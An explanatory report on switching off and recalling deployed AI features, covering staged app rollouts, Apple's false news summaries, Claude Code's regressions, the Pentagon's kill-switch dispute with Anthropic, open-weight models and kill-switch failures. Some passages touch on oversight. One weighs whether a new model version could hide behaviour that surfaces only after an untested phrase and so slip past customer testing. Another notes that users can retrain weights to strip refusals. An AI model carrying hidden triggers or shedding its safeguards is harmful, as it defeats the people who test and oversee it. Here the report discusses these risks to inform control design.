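| Who gets the update | A random sample of users who have automatic updates on | A random sample of users, in chosen countries if the developer wishes |
| Pace | 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% on successive days | The developer sets each percentage |
| How to stop it | Pause it, for up to 30 days in total | Halt it, and resume later if the update proves harmless |
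| People who already have the update | They keep it | They keep it |

Pausing a phased release on Apple's App Store doesn't fully stop a faulty update from spreading either. According to Apple's *Release a version update in phases*, anyone can download the new version manually at any time during the phased release. Removing the app from sale ends the phased release, and when the app returns, everyone can get the new version immediately.

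Google lets a developer choose the countries for a rollout but doesn't let them remove any once it has begun. If a fault affects only users in Brazil, the developer has to halt the rollout everywhere. Google's *Release app updates with staged rollouts* also states that if a developer starts a new rollout before finishing the last one, it goes to the same group of users, so the people with the faulty version get the fix first.

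Google now lets developers halt an update even after releasing it to everyone, a feature that Android Authority (2025) reported in May 2025 was coming. Google then offers the previous version again to new users and to anyone who hasn't installed the halted one. Google's *Halting a fully rolled-out release* warns that this may achieve little if most users have already updated. Developers also can't halt an app's first release, since there is no earlier version to offer.

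ASO.dev's *Google Play release strategies* explains that a developer can't send users back to the old version. The developer can instead release the old code as an update with a higher version number. On Apple's store, a fix submitted while a phased release is paused goes through review like any other update, according to a reply in the developer forum thread *Submitting While Paused When Using "Release a version update in phases"*.

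Releasing a fix in stages delays it. On Apple's schedule, half of users with automatic updates don't get the new version until the seventh day. Developers can skip the remaining stages and release to everyone, which makes sense for an urgent fix.

### The tail of old versions

Publishing a fix starts a slow decline in the number of devices with the fault. Suppose half of the remaining devices update every 10 days. The share still running the old version after t days is:

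```
share(t) = 2^(-t/10)
```

| Days after the fix | Devices still running the feature |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 10 | 50% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 30 | 12.5% |
| 60 | 1.6% |

Adding up these shares over all future days gives the total exposure in device-days. One device-day is one device running the feature for one day.

```
exposure = ∫ 2^(-t/10) dt from 0 to infinity = 10 / ln 2 ≈ 14.4 device-days per device
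```

For a million devices, this comes to 14.4 million device-days. With a server-side switch that takes five minutes, including the time to finish requests already in progress, the total would be about 3,500. If each device produces one harmful output every 1,000 days, there would be about 14,400 harmful outputs after the fix is released, compared with three or four after the server-side switch is flipped. Each day spent writing the fix and getting it through review adds another million device-days.

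The model is optimistic because it assumes every device eventually updates. If 5% never do, they add about 18 device-days per device in the fleet over the first year, more than all the other devices combined. Guo and colleagues counted the versions of Meta's largest Android app in use and found a similar tail of old ones.

| Age of the installed version | Share of installations |
|---|---|
| More than 63 days | 66% |
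| More than 77 days | 27% |
| More than 217 days | 10% |
| More than 504 days | 5% |
| More than 987 days | 1% |

Between 63 and 77 days, the share fell at a rate that would halve it in about 11 days, close to the model's assumption. A tenth of installations were more than 217 days old, though almost none would have been if the share had kept falling at that rate. The oldest version still in use was nearly seven years old. Some of these phones may be unable to run newer versions, in which case their owners couldn't install a fix.

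The company that controls the operating system can use automatic updates to move the remaining users off old versions sooner. Smith (2025), in *Considerations for New iOS Versions*, tracked which version of iOS, the iPhone's operating system, people had when they first downloaded his app Widgetsmith. The share with iOS 18 reached about 60% on the launch weekend, dropped to 40% and then rose slowly. It jumped to about 80% in late November 2024, when Apple turned on automatic updates broadly. But this was a large yearly upgrade, and people may install small corrections sooner.

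### Apple's news summaries

Apple was slow to withdraw its on-device notification summaries, even though it makes the phone, the operating system and the model. The feature condensed several notifications into a line or two. In December 2024, in the week it launched in the United Kingdom, it combined three alerts from the BBC's news app into a summary that began "Luigi Mangione shoots himself". Mangione, who was accused of murdering the head of an American health insurer, had not shot himself. The rest of the summary was accurate, and all of it appeared under the BBC's name.

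The BBC complained to Apple, which declined to comment at the time. The feature had already shortened a New York Times alert about an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister to "Netanyahu arrested". Later summaries named a darts player as the winner of a world championship final before it took place, and said that the tennis player Rafael Nadal had come out as gay, according to Advanced Television's *Apple suspends AI news after BBC complaints* (2025).

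As Willison (2024) understood it in *BBC complains to Apple over misleading shooting headline*, a language model with about three billion parameters wrote the summaries on the device. The Independent pointed out that different users could therefore see different summaries. Generating the summaries on the device probably made the errors harder for Apple to detect as well as to stop, since Apple couldn't check the outputs on its own servers and had to rely on reports and screenshots.

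| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 21, 2024 | The false summary of the New York Times alert appears |
| By December 14, 2024 | The BBC complains about the Mangione summary |
| January 6, 2025 | Apple promises an update that will label summaries more clearly |
| January 16, 2025 | News of the suspension appears, with the change in a test version of iOS 18.3 |
| January 27, 2025 | Apple releases iOS 18.3 to the public |

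Apple first planned to tell readers that software had written the false headlines, but not to remove them. iphonewalle's *Apple Intelligence Update Will Add Clarification to Prevent Fake Headline Confusion* (2025) dates this plan to January 6. After more criticism, Apple suspended summaries for news and entertainment apps. The BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts* quotes Apple as saying they would be "temporarily unavailable". Summaries for other apps continued, but now appeared in italics.

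Apple had removed only one category of app from one feature. But people who didn't use test versions of iOS had to wait for the public release, at least 44 days after the BBC's complaint, unless they turned the summaries off themselves. They also had to accept the rest of the update. It switched Apple Intelligence on by default on supported devices, according to a copy of a report from The Verge on techyes.

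Apple's published figures don't show how quickly phones received the correction, because they combine all versions of iOS 18 and every affected phone already had one. MacRumors (2025) reported that on January 21, six days before the release, 68% of all iPhones and 76% of those introduced in the previous four years had iOS 18.

The previous year's updates give a rough comparison. Apple released iOS 17.3 in late January 2024. On January 31, most devices still ran iOS 17.2, according to TelemetryDeck's *iOS versions market share in February 2024* (2024), which draws on data from apps that use the company's analytics. By March 1, most ran iOS 17.3, according to TelemetryDeck's *iOS versions market share in March 2024* (2024). If iOS 18.3 spread at a similar pace, most affected phones probably lost the news summaries within about five weeks. If the share of phones with the summaries halved every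 ten days, as in the model above, an eighth would still have had them on February 26.

There is no public evidence that Apple could turn off news summaries remotely in iOS 18.1 or 18.2. Given the criticism it faced, Apple would probably have used such a switch if it had one, so most likely it didn't. According to iDownloadBlog's *Apple has temporarily disabled notification summaries for news and entertainment*, users saw a message in the new version's settings that news summaries would "automatically appear when available", so that version may have contained a switch. However, Apple also said the summaries would return in a future software update.

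Apple can deliver AI models separately from the operating system, at least on Macs. The Eclectic Light Company's *Cryptexes, AI and Creedence Clearwater Revival* (2025) reports finding 23 sealed disk images on a Mac, totaling 7.2 gigabytes, most of which held parts of Apple Intelligence. One has "summarization" in its name. Apple had installed them with a system update but could also install or replace them separately. Withdrawing the summarization component might have stopped the false headlines sooner, but it would probably have stopped harmless summaries too, because the component may be unable to distinguish a news app from a group chat.

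### Claude Code's three faults

Claude Code runs on the programmer's computer and sends requests to a hosted model. In spring 2026, users complained for weeks that Claude Code had gotten worse, although the model hadn't changed. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the software around the model.

| Change | Introduced | Reversed or fixed | Duration |
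|---|---|---|---|
| Less thinking by default | March 4 | April 7 | 34 days |
| Deleting old reasoning after a break | March 26 | April 10, in version 2.1.101 | 15 days |
| An instruction to write less | April 16 | April 20, in version 2.1.116 | 4 days |

Anthropic made the first change deliberately, lowering Claude Code's default "effort" setting, which controls how long the model thinks, from high to medium. At high effort, the model sometimes thought for so long that the program appeared frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort was much faster and only slightly less capable. Users could change the setting back, and Anthropic added notices to remind them, but most kept the new default. After more complaints, Anthropic restored the higher default.

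The second change was meant to make it cheaper to resume a session after an hour's break. Claude Code normally sends the model its earlier reasoning with each request, so that it can see why it made its previous edits. The change should have deleted the old reasoning once, but a bug deleted it on every turn for the rest of the session. The model kept working but had less and less of its earlier reasoning to refer to, so it repeated itself and made odd choices. Each deletion also prevented the servers from reusing work saved from earlier requests, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits sooner.

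The bug got through human and automated code reviews, several kinds of tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce. One involved message queuing and ran only on servers for internal users. The other changed how the program displayed the model's thinking, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public version. Anthropic needed more than a week to find the cause. When a company uses flags to test features on its own staff, as many do, the staff may not be using the same product as the customers.

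The third change was an instruction in the system prompt that limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and usually 100 words in a final answer. Several weeks of testing had shown no harm. During the investigation, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a wider set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop in performance. The company removed the instruction in the next release.

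Anthropic released the fixes for the reasoning bug and the prompt in numbered versions of Claude Code. The program usually updates itself, so most users probably got the fixes soon, but someone who stayed on version 2.1.100 would still have had the reasoning bug after April 10. According to InfoQ, one Reddit user reported that the instructions to be brief were still in the prompt after Anthropic announced their removal. The user may have been running an old version, or the prompt may have had similar wording elsewhere.

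Anthropic may have had a quicker fix because the model was hosted. With each request, the faulty program sent an instruction to delete reasoning, and the servers could perhaps have ignored it when it came from Claude Code. They would still have had to apply it for other customers, who might use it correctly. This kind of repair is impossible when both the program and the model are on the user's computer.

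Software on users' machines also leaves records they can examine. InfoQ describes an audit by Stella Laurenzo, who analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files and found that the tool had shifted from researching a problem first towards editing straight away. Customers of a hosted chatbot can save their conversations, but they rarely have such detailed records of what the software did.

Anthropic responded by having more staff use the exact public version. It also promised to test every system prompt change more widely, and to use soak periods and gradual rollouts for changes that might make the model less capable.

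### Designing on-device features for recall

A developer can avoid much of this delay by building a switch into an on-device feature before release. A phone that summarizes notifications could run these checks before each summary:

```
if hours_since_last_check > 24: show the original notification
if not flag_is_on("news_summaries"): show the original notification
otherwise: summarize the notification
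```

The first line lets the phone use the feature for only 24 hours after its last successful check, like a lease. If the provider turns off the flag, every phone running this code stops using the feature within 24 hours, including those that never reconnect. If the phones last checked at evenly spread times, the average exposure is about half a day, compared with 14.4 days in the update model. Meta's system can similarly require an app to fetch new settings before it starts if its current ones are older than a chosen age. Meta leaves this limit off by default in its own apps and relies on emergency pushes.

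Firebase offers a faster method, in which the app keeps a connection open and fetches new values when a developer publishes them, without waiting for the usual 12-hour interval. The open connection uses more battery, so Firebase recommends it only for the parts of an app that need instant changes. An emergency switch for a harmful feature could reasonably be one of them, but much of the speed is lost if the app waits until its next start to apply the new value.

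A developer can also deliver the model as a separate component. Chrome does this with Gemini Nano, a small language model that websites can use for tasks such as summarizing text. Google's *Understand built-in model management in Chrome* (2025) explains that Chrome downloads the model when a website or feature first needs it, and checks for a newer one each time the browser starts. It keeps using the old model while the new one downloads, then switches without restarting.

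Chrome can also delete the model, even while a website is using it. It does this if the computer runs short of disk space, if a company's administrator disables the feature, or if the user goes 30 days without meeting the conditions for having the model. Google's list of reasons doesn't include an emergency recall, but the same mechanism could presumably carry one out. Chrome checks for new models only at startup, so a browser left open for a week might keep a faulty model that long. Replacing the model also requires a full download, so deletion would be quicker on a slow connection.

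Microsoft uses a flag system called Known Issue Rollback to reverse parts of a Windows update after people have installed it. When its programmers fix an ordinary bug, they leave the old code in place alongside the new, and a setting on the computer determines which runs. If the fix causes trouble, Microsoft changes the setting through its update service, and the computer goes back to the old code while keeping the rest of the update.

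*Known Issue Rollback* (Vernon, 2021) describes an April 2020 update that stopped some games from running because Windows no longer recognized players' add-on purchases. Microsoft's social media team noticed about a dozen similar complaints on April 27, when just over 110,000 computers had the update. Two days later, engineers found the faulty change. At 7:40 that evening they decided to reverse it, and by 10 pm they had started sending out the new setting. The setting had reached 145 million computers by 6 pm the next day and 236 million by May 3.

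Only about 170,000 computers had the faulty update when engineers found the cause, so nearly all of the 236 million had not received it when they got the rollback. Microsoft's speed therefore depended partly on noticing the problem early in the rollout. The new setting also took effect only after a restart, so fewer computers had stopped running the faulty code than had received the setting.

Microsoft now says home computers download and install a rollback within 24 hours, though some still need a restart. Computers that don't connect to its update service get neither updates nor rollbacks. Microsoft doesn't roll back security fixes, because restoring the old code would leave the computer open to attack. Reversing an AI feature could create a similar problem if the earlier model lacked a safeguard that the new one has.

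### The price of a remote switch

People often choose on-device models because they work without a connection and keep data private. A lease limits how long they work offline. With a one-day lease, someone on a three-day hike would lose the feature after the first day, even if nothing was wrong with it. Losing news summaries would be a minor nuisance, but losing a translation tool abroad could be serious. A provider could give low-risk features a longer lease, or let them keep working offline indefinitely, and accept slower recall.

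The check can be fairly private, because a phone can request a list of current settings without sending the text it summarizes. The phone still contacts the provider regularly, and the provider may learn when the device is in use and which version it has. Systems that target particular groups need more information. Meta, for example, can direct an emergency push by phone model, country or language.

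A remote switch also gives the provider lasting power over software on somebody else's machine. In early May 2026, a security researcher found that Chrome had been downloading Gemini Nano, a file of about 4 gigabytes, to people's computers without asking, according to Windows Report's *Google Is Testing a 'High-Engagement Signal' Trigger*. Thurrott's *Google Clarifies How Chrome’s Built-In AI Features Use Local Storage* quotes Google's reply that it had offered the model since 2024 and used it for security features such as detecting scams, without sending users' data to the cloud. Google later began testing code that would download the model only after a sign that somebody was likely to use it.

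Users have little say in these downloads once they begin. Mummery (2026), in *What's the best way to prematurely terminate a model download*, asked how to let people cancel one, and Google's Thomas Steiner replied that users couldn't stop it. In an earlier reply to Ellis (2025), Steiner wrote that users wouldn't know when Chrome had updated the model. Silent updates let a provider withdraw a dangerous model without waiting for millions of people to act. But the provider could also use them to install a worse model or remove a feature that people rely on, and users might not find out why their software had changed.

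Microsoft activates rollbacks on home computers itself, but on computers that a company manages, the company's administrator has to download the setting and apply it. The administrator can therefore refuse a change that would disrupt the business. This also makes rollbacks slower, because a harmful feature will keep running until the administrator learns of the problem, applies the setting and restarts the computers.

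## Models running on infrastructure the provider does not control

Many AI models run where the developer can't apply a change alone, as is the case with Windows on company-managed computers. A developer's switch works only if it can reach the system running the model, and on someone else's servers that often requires the owner's cooperation.

| Where the model runs | Who can stop it directly | What the developer can do |
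|---|---|---|
| The developer's own service | The developer | Change a flag |
| A third-party cloud | Usually the cloud company | Ask the cloud company to remove the model |
| A customer's isolated network | The customer | Withhold new versions |
| The computers of people who downloaded the weights | Each person with a copy | Stop offering the download |

Models on phones and in browsers also run on other people's hardware, but the companies that ship them can usually update them.

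### Models sold through a cloud company

Many businesses get a model through a cloud company whose contract and security settings they already use. According to Amazon's 2025 documentation for Bedrock, its service for using AI models, Amazon copies each developer's model into accounts that the Bedrock team runs. Developers have no access to those accounts, so they can't see customers' prompts there. They would presumably also need Amazon's help to stop a model.

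A customer who wants to know who can suspend a model has to find out whose servers run it, because the company offering the service may not control them. When Microsoft began offering Claude through its Foundry service in November 2025, for example, the models ran on Anthropic's infrastructure, so Anthropic could have refused requests itself.

Amazon's documentation in 2025 promised Bedrock customers at least six months' notice before a model's retirement. This gives customers time to test a replacement but does not protect them in an emergency. When Amazon revoked access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 at Anthropic's request, customers got far less than six months' warning. Involving a second company can also slow repairs, and Anthropic's September 2025 routing fix reached Bedrock last.

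The model developer may also have fewer switches on a cloud platform. A bank that builds an assistant on Amazon Bedrock writes its own system prompt and connects its own tools. If one of those tools becomes dangerous in combination with the model, the model developer has no flag to turn it off. The developer can ask the bank to disconnect the tool, or ask Amazon to withdraw the model from all customers.

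Customers and resellers can also cut off access to a model themselves, without the provider's help. On February 27, 2026, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how they did it. The General Services Administration, which buys technology for the government, said its USAi platform would immediately suspend all Anthropic models. The government's personnel office blocked access to Claude, and the Department of Homeland Security told its staff to set up firewall blocks.

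### The Pentagon and the kill switch

Trump's order came out of a dispute between Anthropic and the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War. The Pentagon had used Claude since 2024 under terms that prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It then demanded the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes, and Anthropic refused to drop those restrictions. On March 3, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws. Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts.

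Engadget's *Defense Department says Anthropic poses 'unacceptable risk' to national security* quotes a court filing in which the Pentagon warned that Anthropic could disable its technology or alter Claude's behaviour, before or during wartime operations, if the company felt its "red lines" were being crossed. A commander who depends on a system mid-operation has no time to negotiate with its supplier, so even a small chance of interference could matter a great deal.

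The Pentagon's evidence was mostly about Anthropic's attitude. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with the company, cited an incident in which an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Press reports connected the incident to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection to Claude's use in the operation. Michael also said that Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon in a December meeting that it would need to call them in real time for an exception to a red line.

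AI News' *Anthropic denies it could sabotage AI tools during war* (2026) quotes a March declaration by Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector. He wrote that the company had no back door or "remote 'kill switch'", and that its staff could not log into a Pentagon system to change or disable a running model.

Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed on April 22, sets out the technical argument. The Pentagon uses versions of the model called Claude Gov through partner companies' platforms. Once a model is running in a secure government network, Anthropic can't see how the Pentagon uses it or operate any classifiers or monitoring there. The model is static, meaning it doesn't change on its own, and Anthropic can't send it changes that the Pentagon hasn't approved. If the Pentagon lets Anthropic's engineers work on a deployed model, it supervises them.

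The contract therefore prohibited the two uses, but Anthropic had no software to enforce the prohibition. Claude Gov includes a monitor that scores prompts for risk, but the monitor can't block anything and Anthropic can't see the scores. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that can intervene. In 2025 that version refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem.

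### From the running model to the next one

The government soon relied less on the risk of a remote shut-off. Michael's March 17 declaration had called it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off. His next declaration, a week later, discussed only the risk from updates. At a hearing the same day, Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in San Francisco wondered why questioning how the military used a product would make anyone suspect a company of building in a kill switch. S&P Global reports that the government's lawyer did not dispute that Anthropic couldn't alter a deployed model. He also conceded that the government had no evidence that the company could update a model without the Pentagon's consent, though an audit was under way.

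The second case was before the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. In April the court declined to suspend the designation while it considered the case, noting among other things that the Pentagon relied on Anthropic for regular updates. In its *Order* (2026), the court also told both sides to explain whether and how Anthropic could affect its models before or after delivering the models or updates to them.

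Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* reports that at the oral argument in May, Judge Gregory Katsas said that, setting aside the real-time kill switch, the Pentagon would still have a model it couldn't predict, and in three months it would need a new one that was totally different. Judge Karen Henderson saw no evidence of malice and called the designation "a spectacular overreach".

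These arguments concern several kinds of interference, and Anthropic's power over them differs.

| Kind of interference | Could Anthropic do it to the Pentagon? |
|---|---|
| Shutting off a running model | No, and the government stopped disputing this |
| Altering a running model | Not without the Pentagon's approval |
| Training unwanted behaviour into a new version | In principle, if tests failed to detect it |
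| Refusing to supply a new version | Yes, subject to its contracts and any legal order |

The issue in the third row became the main technical one. Anthropic can't patch Claude like ordinary software, so it has to train a new model to replace the old one completely. The cloud providers and the Pentagon test each new model before approving it, using prompts that resemble real tasks. These tests would probably reveal a model that openly refused to help with surveillance, but they might miss one that failed only in a rare situation or after a phrase no tester tried. This problem affects any supplier's model, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other "black box" models. Its remaining reason for singling out Anthropic was that it didn't trust the company.

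On August 27, Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims and set aside one of the two designations. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California pointed out that many suppliers could try to slip unwanted functions into an update, and that the Pentagon had not explained why its own testing was inadequate. Lin concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for criticizing it. She also read the law behind the designation she set aside as covering covert sabotage, not an open disagreement about a contract.

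The D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation on September 25, by two votes to one, under a law with a broader definition of risk. Bot Mutiny quotes the majority's answer to the point about the kill switch, which was that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour by training each new version, and the Pentagon can't use systems "trapped in amber". The majority also concluded that a supplier could "manipulate" a product without a bad motive. Henderson dissented, arguing that the word required deliberate subversion and deception, and that Anthropic had been open about its restrictions.

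The majority's point about new versions is strong, even to someone who thinks the designation was excessive. An isolated network protects the current model from its developer, but the customer still needs the developer for the next one. The point is weaker as an argument for banning a supplier altogether, because the Pentagon could have tested each new version, kept the old one until it was satisfied with the new one, or bought from someone else.

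On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to agree to rehear it, because that court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

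### Who should hold the switch

The US government wanted opposite things from Anthropic within a few months. In March, the Pentagon treated the possibility of a remote shut-off as a national security threat. In June, the government issued an order that Anthropic could obey the same evening only by shutting off Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The first demand makes sense for a military customer, who fears that the system will stop when lives depend on it, and the second makes sense for a safety regulator, who fears that a dangerous system will keep running.

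A single copy of a model can't fully satisfy both the customer and the regulator. If Anthropic can shut it off remotely, the customer has to trust Anthropic and worry about an enemy stealing the credentials. If only the customer can shut it off, the regulator has to trust the customer. Suppose researchers discovered that a version of Claude Gov gave dangerously wrong answers about one type of weapon. Anthropic could warn the Pentagon, but officers there would decide whether to stop using the model. Anthropic might also take longer to discover such a fault, because it can't see the prompts.

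One possible compromise is to leave the switch with the customer, but require the developer to report serious faults and the customer to name someone who could act on a report at any hour. A regulator could then inspect the customer's records and watch a test of the switch. This works less well when the customer is a powerful part of the government. A lease that stops the model unless the developer renews it would give the regulator more assurance, but it is close to what the Pentagon feared, since a broken connection could disable the system during an operation.

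Customers also need protection from a supplier that stops providing new versions. Before the designation, Anthropic had promised to help the Pentagon move to another provider without disrupting its operations. The Pentagon gave its own staff up to 180 days to remove Claude, which suggests that a large organization may need that long to replace a model even when it wants to move quickly. A contract could guarantee a handover period of similar length.

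### Why published weights cannot be recalled

Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download, and users run the models with their own software. This needs no connection to the developer, so the developer receives no requests it could refuse. A model with 7 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, is about 14 gigabytes and fits on a cheap memory stick.

The developer could include a check that contacts its servers before the model runs. But that check would be in the software around the weights, so the user could delete it or load the weights with a different program. Users can also retrain a model to remove its refusals. On a phone, the operating system can make such tampering difficult, but someone with a plain copy of the weights controls everything that runs them.

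If 10,000 people download a model and 99% of them delete it when the developer asks, 100 people still have copies, and any of them can upload the model again. Websites can search for identical files, but retraining or compressing the model changes the file so that it no longer matches.

In August 2025, Microsoft published the code and weights for VibeVoice, a system that turns text into realistic speech. It disabled the public code repository in September after finding that people had used the system in ways it hadn't intended. By then, other developers had made copies, and they kept distributing the code and the larger model, as the original licence allowed.

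Removing a download can still reduce harm, especially in the first few hours, when few people have the file. Later it mostly deters casual users and breaks programs that fetch the model automatically from the official page, while determined users will look for a copy elsewhere.

Changing a model's licence has less effect on copies already released, because the new terms usually apply only to versions released under them. The Apache 2.0 licence, which many developers use for open models, describes its copyright permission as irrevocable. Some other licences end if the user breaks their terms, and then require the user to delete the model. The developer could enforce this against a company that uses the model openly, but is unlikely to find an anonymous fraudster running the model at home.

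The developer can also stop hosting the model and ask other hosting companies to do the same. This works better for large models. Almost anyone can run a small speech model on a home computer, but most people can use a model that needs a server full of AI chips only if a company hosts it. A few hosting companies could therefore cut off most of a large model's users, though not a government or a large criminal group with its own servers.

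A developer unsure about a model can offer it only as a hosted service for a few months before publishing the weights. During that time it can still withdraw the model if a serious fault appears. The delay won't reveal what people might do after retraining the model, so the developer has to test for that itself before publishing.

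## When the switch itself fails

A provider can't assume that a kill switch will work, even on its own servers. The switch is software too, and because it runs far less often than the feature it controls, a fault in it can go unnoticed for years. Most well-documented failures come from web infrastructure and stock trading, but AI providers use similar systems for their switches.

### A kill switch that broke websites

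Cloudflare carries traffic between websites and their visitors, and its firewall filters out attacks. In December 2025, the company wanted to protect its customers from a newly disclosed vulnerability in React, a popular tool for building websites. It began gradually raising the maximum amount of each request that the firewall examines from 128 kilobytes to 1 megabyte (Cloudflare, 2025). Engineers then noticed that an internal tool for testing firewall rules couldn't handle the larger size. They didn't need the tool at the time, and it didn't affect customers' traffic, so they turned it off with a kill switch. A different system sent this second change to every server within seconds.

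A firewall rule has a filter that selects some requests and an action to apply to them, such as "block" or "log". The "execute" action runs another set of rules, and the testing tool used it to run its test rules. The kill switch correctly made the servers skip that second set. But later code assumed that every execute rule had produced a record to hold its results. In simplified form:

```
if rule is not killed:
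    rule.record = run(second_set_of_rules)
...
if rule.action == "execute":
    rule.record.results = collect_results()
```

Because the killed rule had no record, the last line failed, and visitors got an error instead of a web page.

| Time (UTC), December 5, 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 08:47 | Cloudflare sends out the change |
| 08:48 | The change has reached the whole network |
| 08:50 | Automatic alerts lead Cloudflare to declare an incident |
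| 09:11 | Engineers reverse the change |
| 09:12 | All traffic is back to normal |

The failure affected customers who used both an older version of Cloudflare's software and its standard set of firewall rules. They accounted for about 28% of the web traffic that Cloudflare handles. The bug had been in the code for many years. Engineers followed a written procedure this time and had used the kill switch several times before, but never on an execute rule.

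Cloudflare rolled out the change that looked risky in stages, and sent the harmless-looking one to every server at once. That second change, turning off the testing tool, wasn't urgent, so staging it would have had almost no downside. But the fast system also helped end the outage, since it delivered the correction to every server within about a minute.

An AI product could contain a similar bug. Suppose a provider turns off web search, and a later line of code counts the search results to decide how many links to show. If the count fails when there are no results, turning off search will crash conversations that could have continued without it.

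Testing every combination of switches is impractical, because even 30 on/off switches have more than a billion combinations. But a provider could test each switch separately with every kind of request. With 30 switches and 20 kinds of request, that makes 600 tests, which a computer could run before every release. Such a test would probably have found Cloudflare's bug.

Lorin Hochstein, who writes about software outages, strongly supports kill switches. In Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025), he argues that systems will always behave in unexpected ways, and that operators cope better if they have more ways to change a running system. But he adds that every reliability feature also makes the system more complex and can create new kinds of failure. In *Quick takes on the GCP public incident write-up* (2025), Hochstein conjectures that most major incidents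 in very reliable systems involve either an attempt to fix a minor problem or a subsystem meant to improve reliability. The December Cloudflare outage fits the second description, though a few well-known cases can't show how common the pattern is.

### An off button without a flag

Six months earlier, much of Google's cloud had failed because of new code with an emergency off button but no feature flag. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a status page from one of Google's customers, reproduces Google's incident report. The fault was in Service Control, which checks that each request to Google's services is authorized and within the customer's quota.

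Google added code for extra quota checks to Service Control on May 29, 2025, and deployed it one region at a time. The staged rollout didn't expose the fault in the code, because the faulty part ran only after a certain kind of policy change, and none occurred during the rollout. On June 12 an update added a policy with some fields left blank, and Google's systems copied it around the world within seconds. The new code couldn't handle the blank fields, so Service Control crashed in every region, restarted and crashed again.

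Google (2025) lists more than 70 affected cloud products, including the interface other companies use to access its Gemini models. The outage also hit OpenAI, according to ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature* (2025).

| Approximate time after the crashes began | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 minutes | Engineers are investigating |
| 10 minutes | They have found the cause and are preparing the off button |
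| 25 minutes | The button is ready |
| 40 minutes | The button has reached every region, and the smaller ones begin to recover |
| 1 hour | Google posts its first public report |
| 2 hours | All regions except us-central1, in Iowa, have recovered |
| 2 hours 40 minutes | Service Control has recovered in us-central1 |

The engineers found the cause quickly but needed another half an hour to prepare the off switch and roll it out everywhere. If the servers had already been checking a flag for the new code, turning that code off might have taken seconds.

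Google's report also states that a flag would have let the company catch the fault in staging, before it reached customers. Hochstein asks how Google can know this, since the code had run on live servers for two weeks without failing. His doubt seems justified, because Google could have turned on the flag in every region by June 11, and the blank fields would still have crashed all of them the next day. A flag would have helped only if the policy had arrived while the feature was on in only a few regions, or if testers had thought to try blank fields.

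Releasing the policy itself one region at a time would have been more reliable, because Google could have stopped it after the first region crashed. Google has promised to release such data gradually and to put every change to critical programs behind a flag that is off by default.

Recovery in Iowa was slow because too many copies of Service Control restarted at once and overloaded the database they all read from. They lacked randomized exponential backoff, in which each program waits for a random time before trying again, and waits longer on average after each failure. Spreading 10,000 requests over 100 seconds, for example, reduces the load on a database from 10,000 requests in one second to about 100 a second. Google had to limit the number of restarts and send some requests to other databases. An AI provider could have the same problem when it restores a popular feature that many users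 and automated programs have been waiting for.

### A flag that should have stayed on

In May 2025 Google had another outage because a configuration change turned off a flag by mistake. The flag controlled how Google Compute Engine, which rents out virtual computers, reported their condition to other software. Google Cloud's *Google Compute Engine (GCE) issue impacting multiple dependent GCP services across zones* (2025) explains that the safety checks that should have forced the change to roll out gradually didn't run.

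Without the flag, some virtual machines got stuck while Google was trying to shut them down. The backlog slowed the creation of new ones in two large US regions. A typical request took minutes instead of seconds, and the slowest took hours. An alert reached engineers after 45 minutes. They then took more than six hours to understand the problem and begin reversing the change, although the reversal took only 26 minutes.

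As with a flag that controls a safety check, "off" was not the safe setting here. Operators need to know in advance what else depends on each kill switch.

### An old flag with a new meaning

The stockbroker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes on August 1, 2012, after reusing an old flag. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes what happened.

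In 2003 Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg but left its code on the servers. Power Peg filled a customer's order by sending smaller orders to the market, and it stopped when it had bought or sold enough shares. In 2005 Knight moved the code that counted the shares to another part of the program. Nobody retested Power Peg, which would now keep sending orders after the customer's order was filled.

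In July 2012 Knight wrote code for a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange and reused the flag that had once activated Power Peg. Knight meant to delete Power Peg at the same time. Staff installed the new code over several days, but a technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work.

| Servers | What happened when an order carried the flag |
|---|---|
| Seven with the new code | The new function ran |
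| One that the technician missed | Power Peg ran |
| All eight, after Knight removed the new code | Power Peg ran |

On August 1 the eighth server received 212 customer orders and sent millions of orders to the market, resulting in four million trades covering 397 million shares. While looking for the cause, Knight's staff uninstalled the new code from the seven servers where it worked, and those servers started running Power Peg as well. The rollback didn't restore the earlier behaviour, as rollbacks usually do, because the old code was reading a flag that Knight now used for something else.

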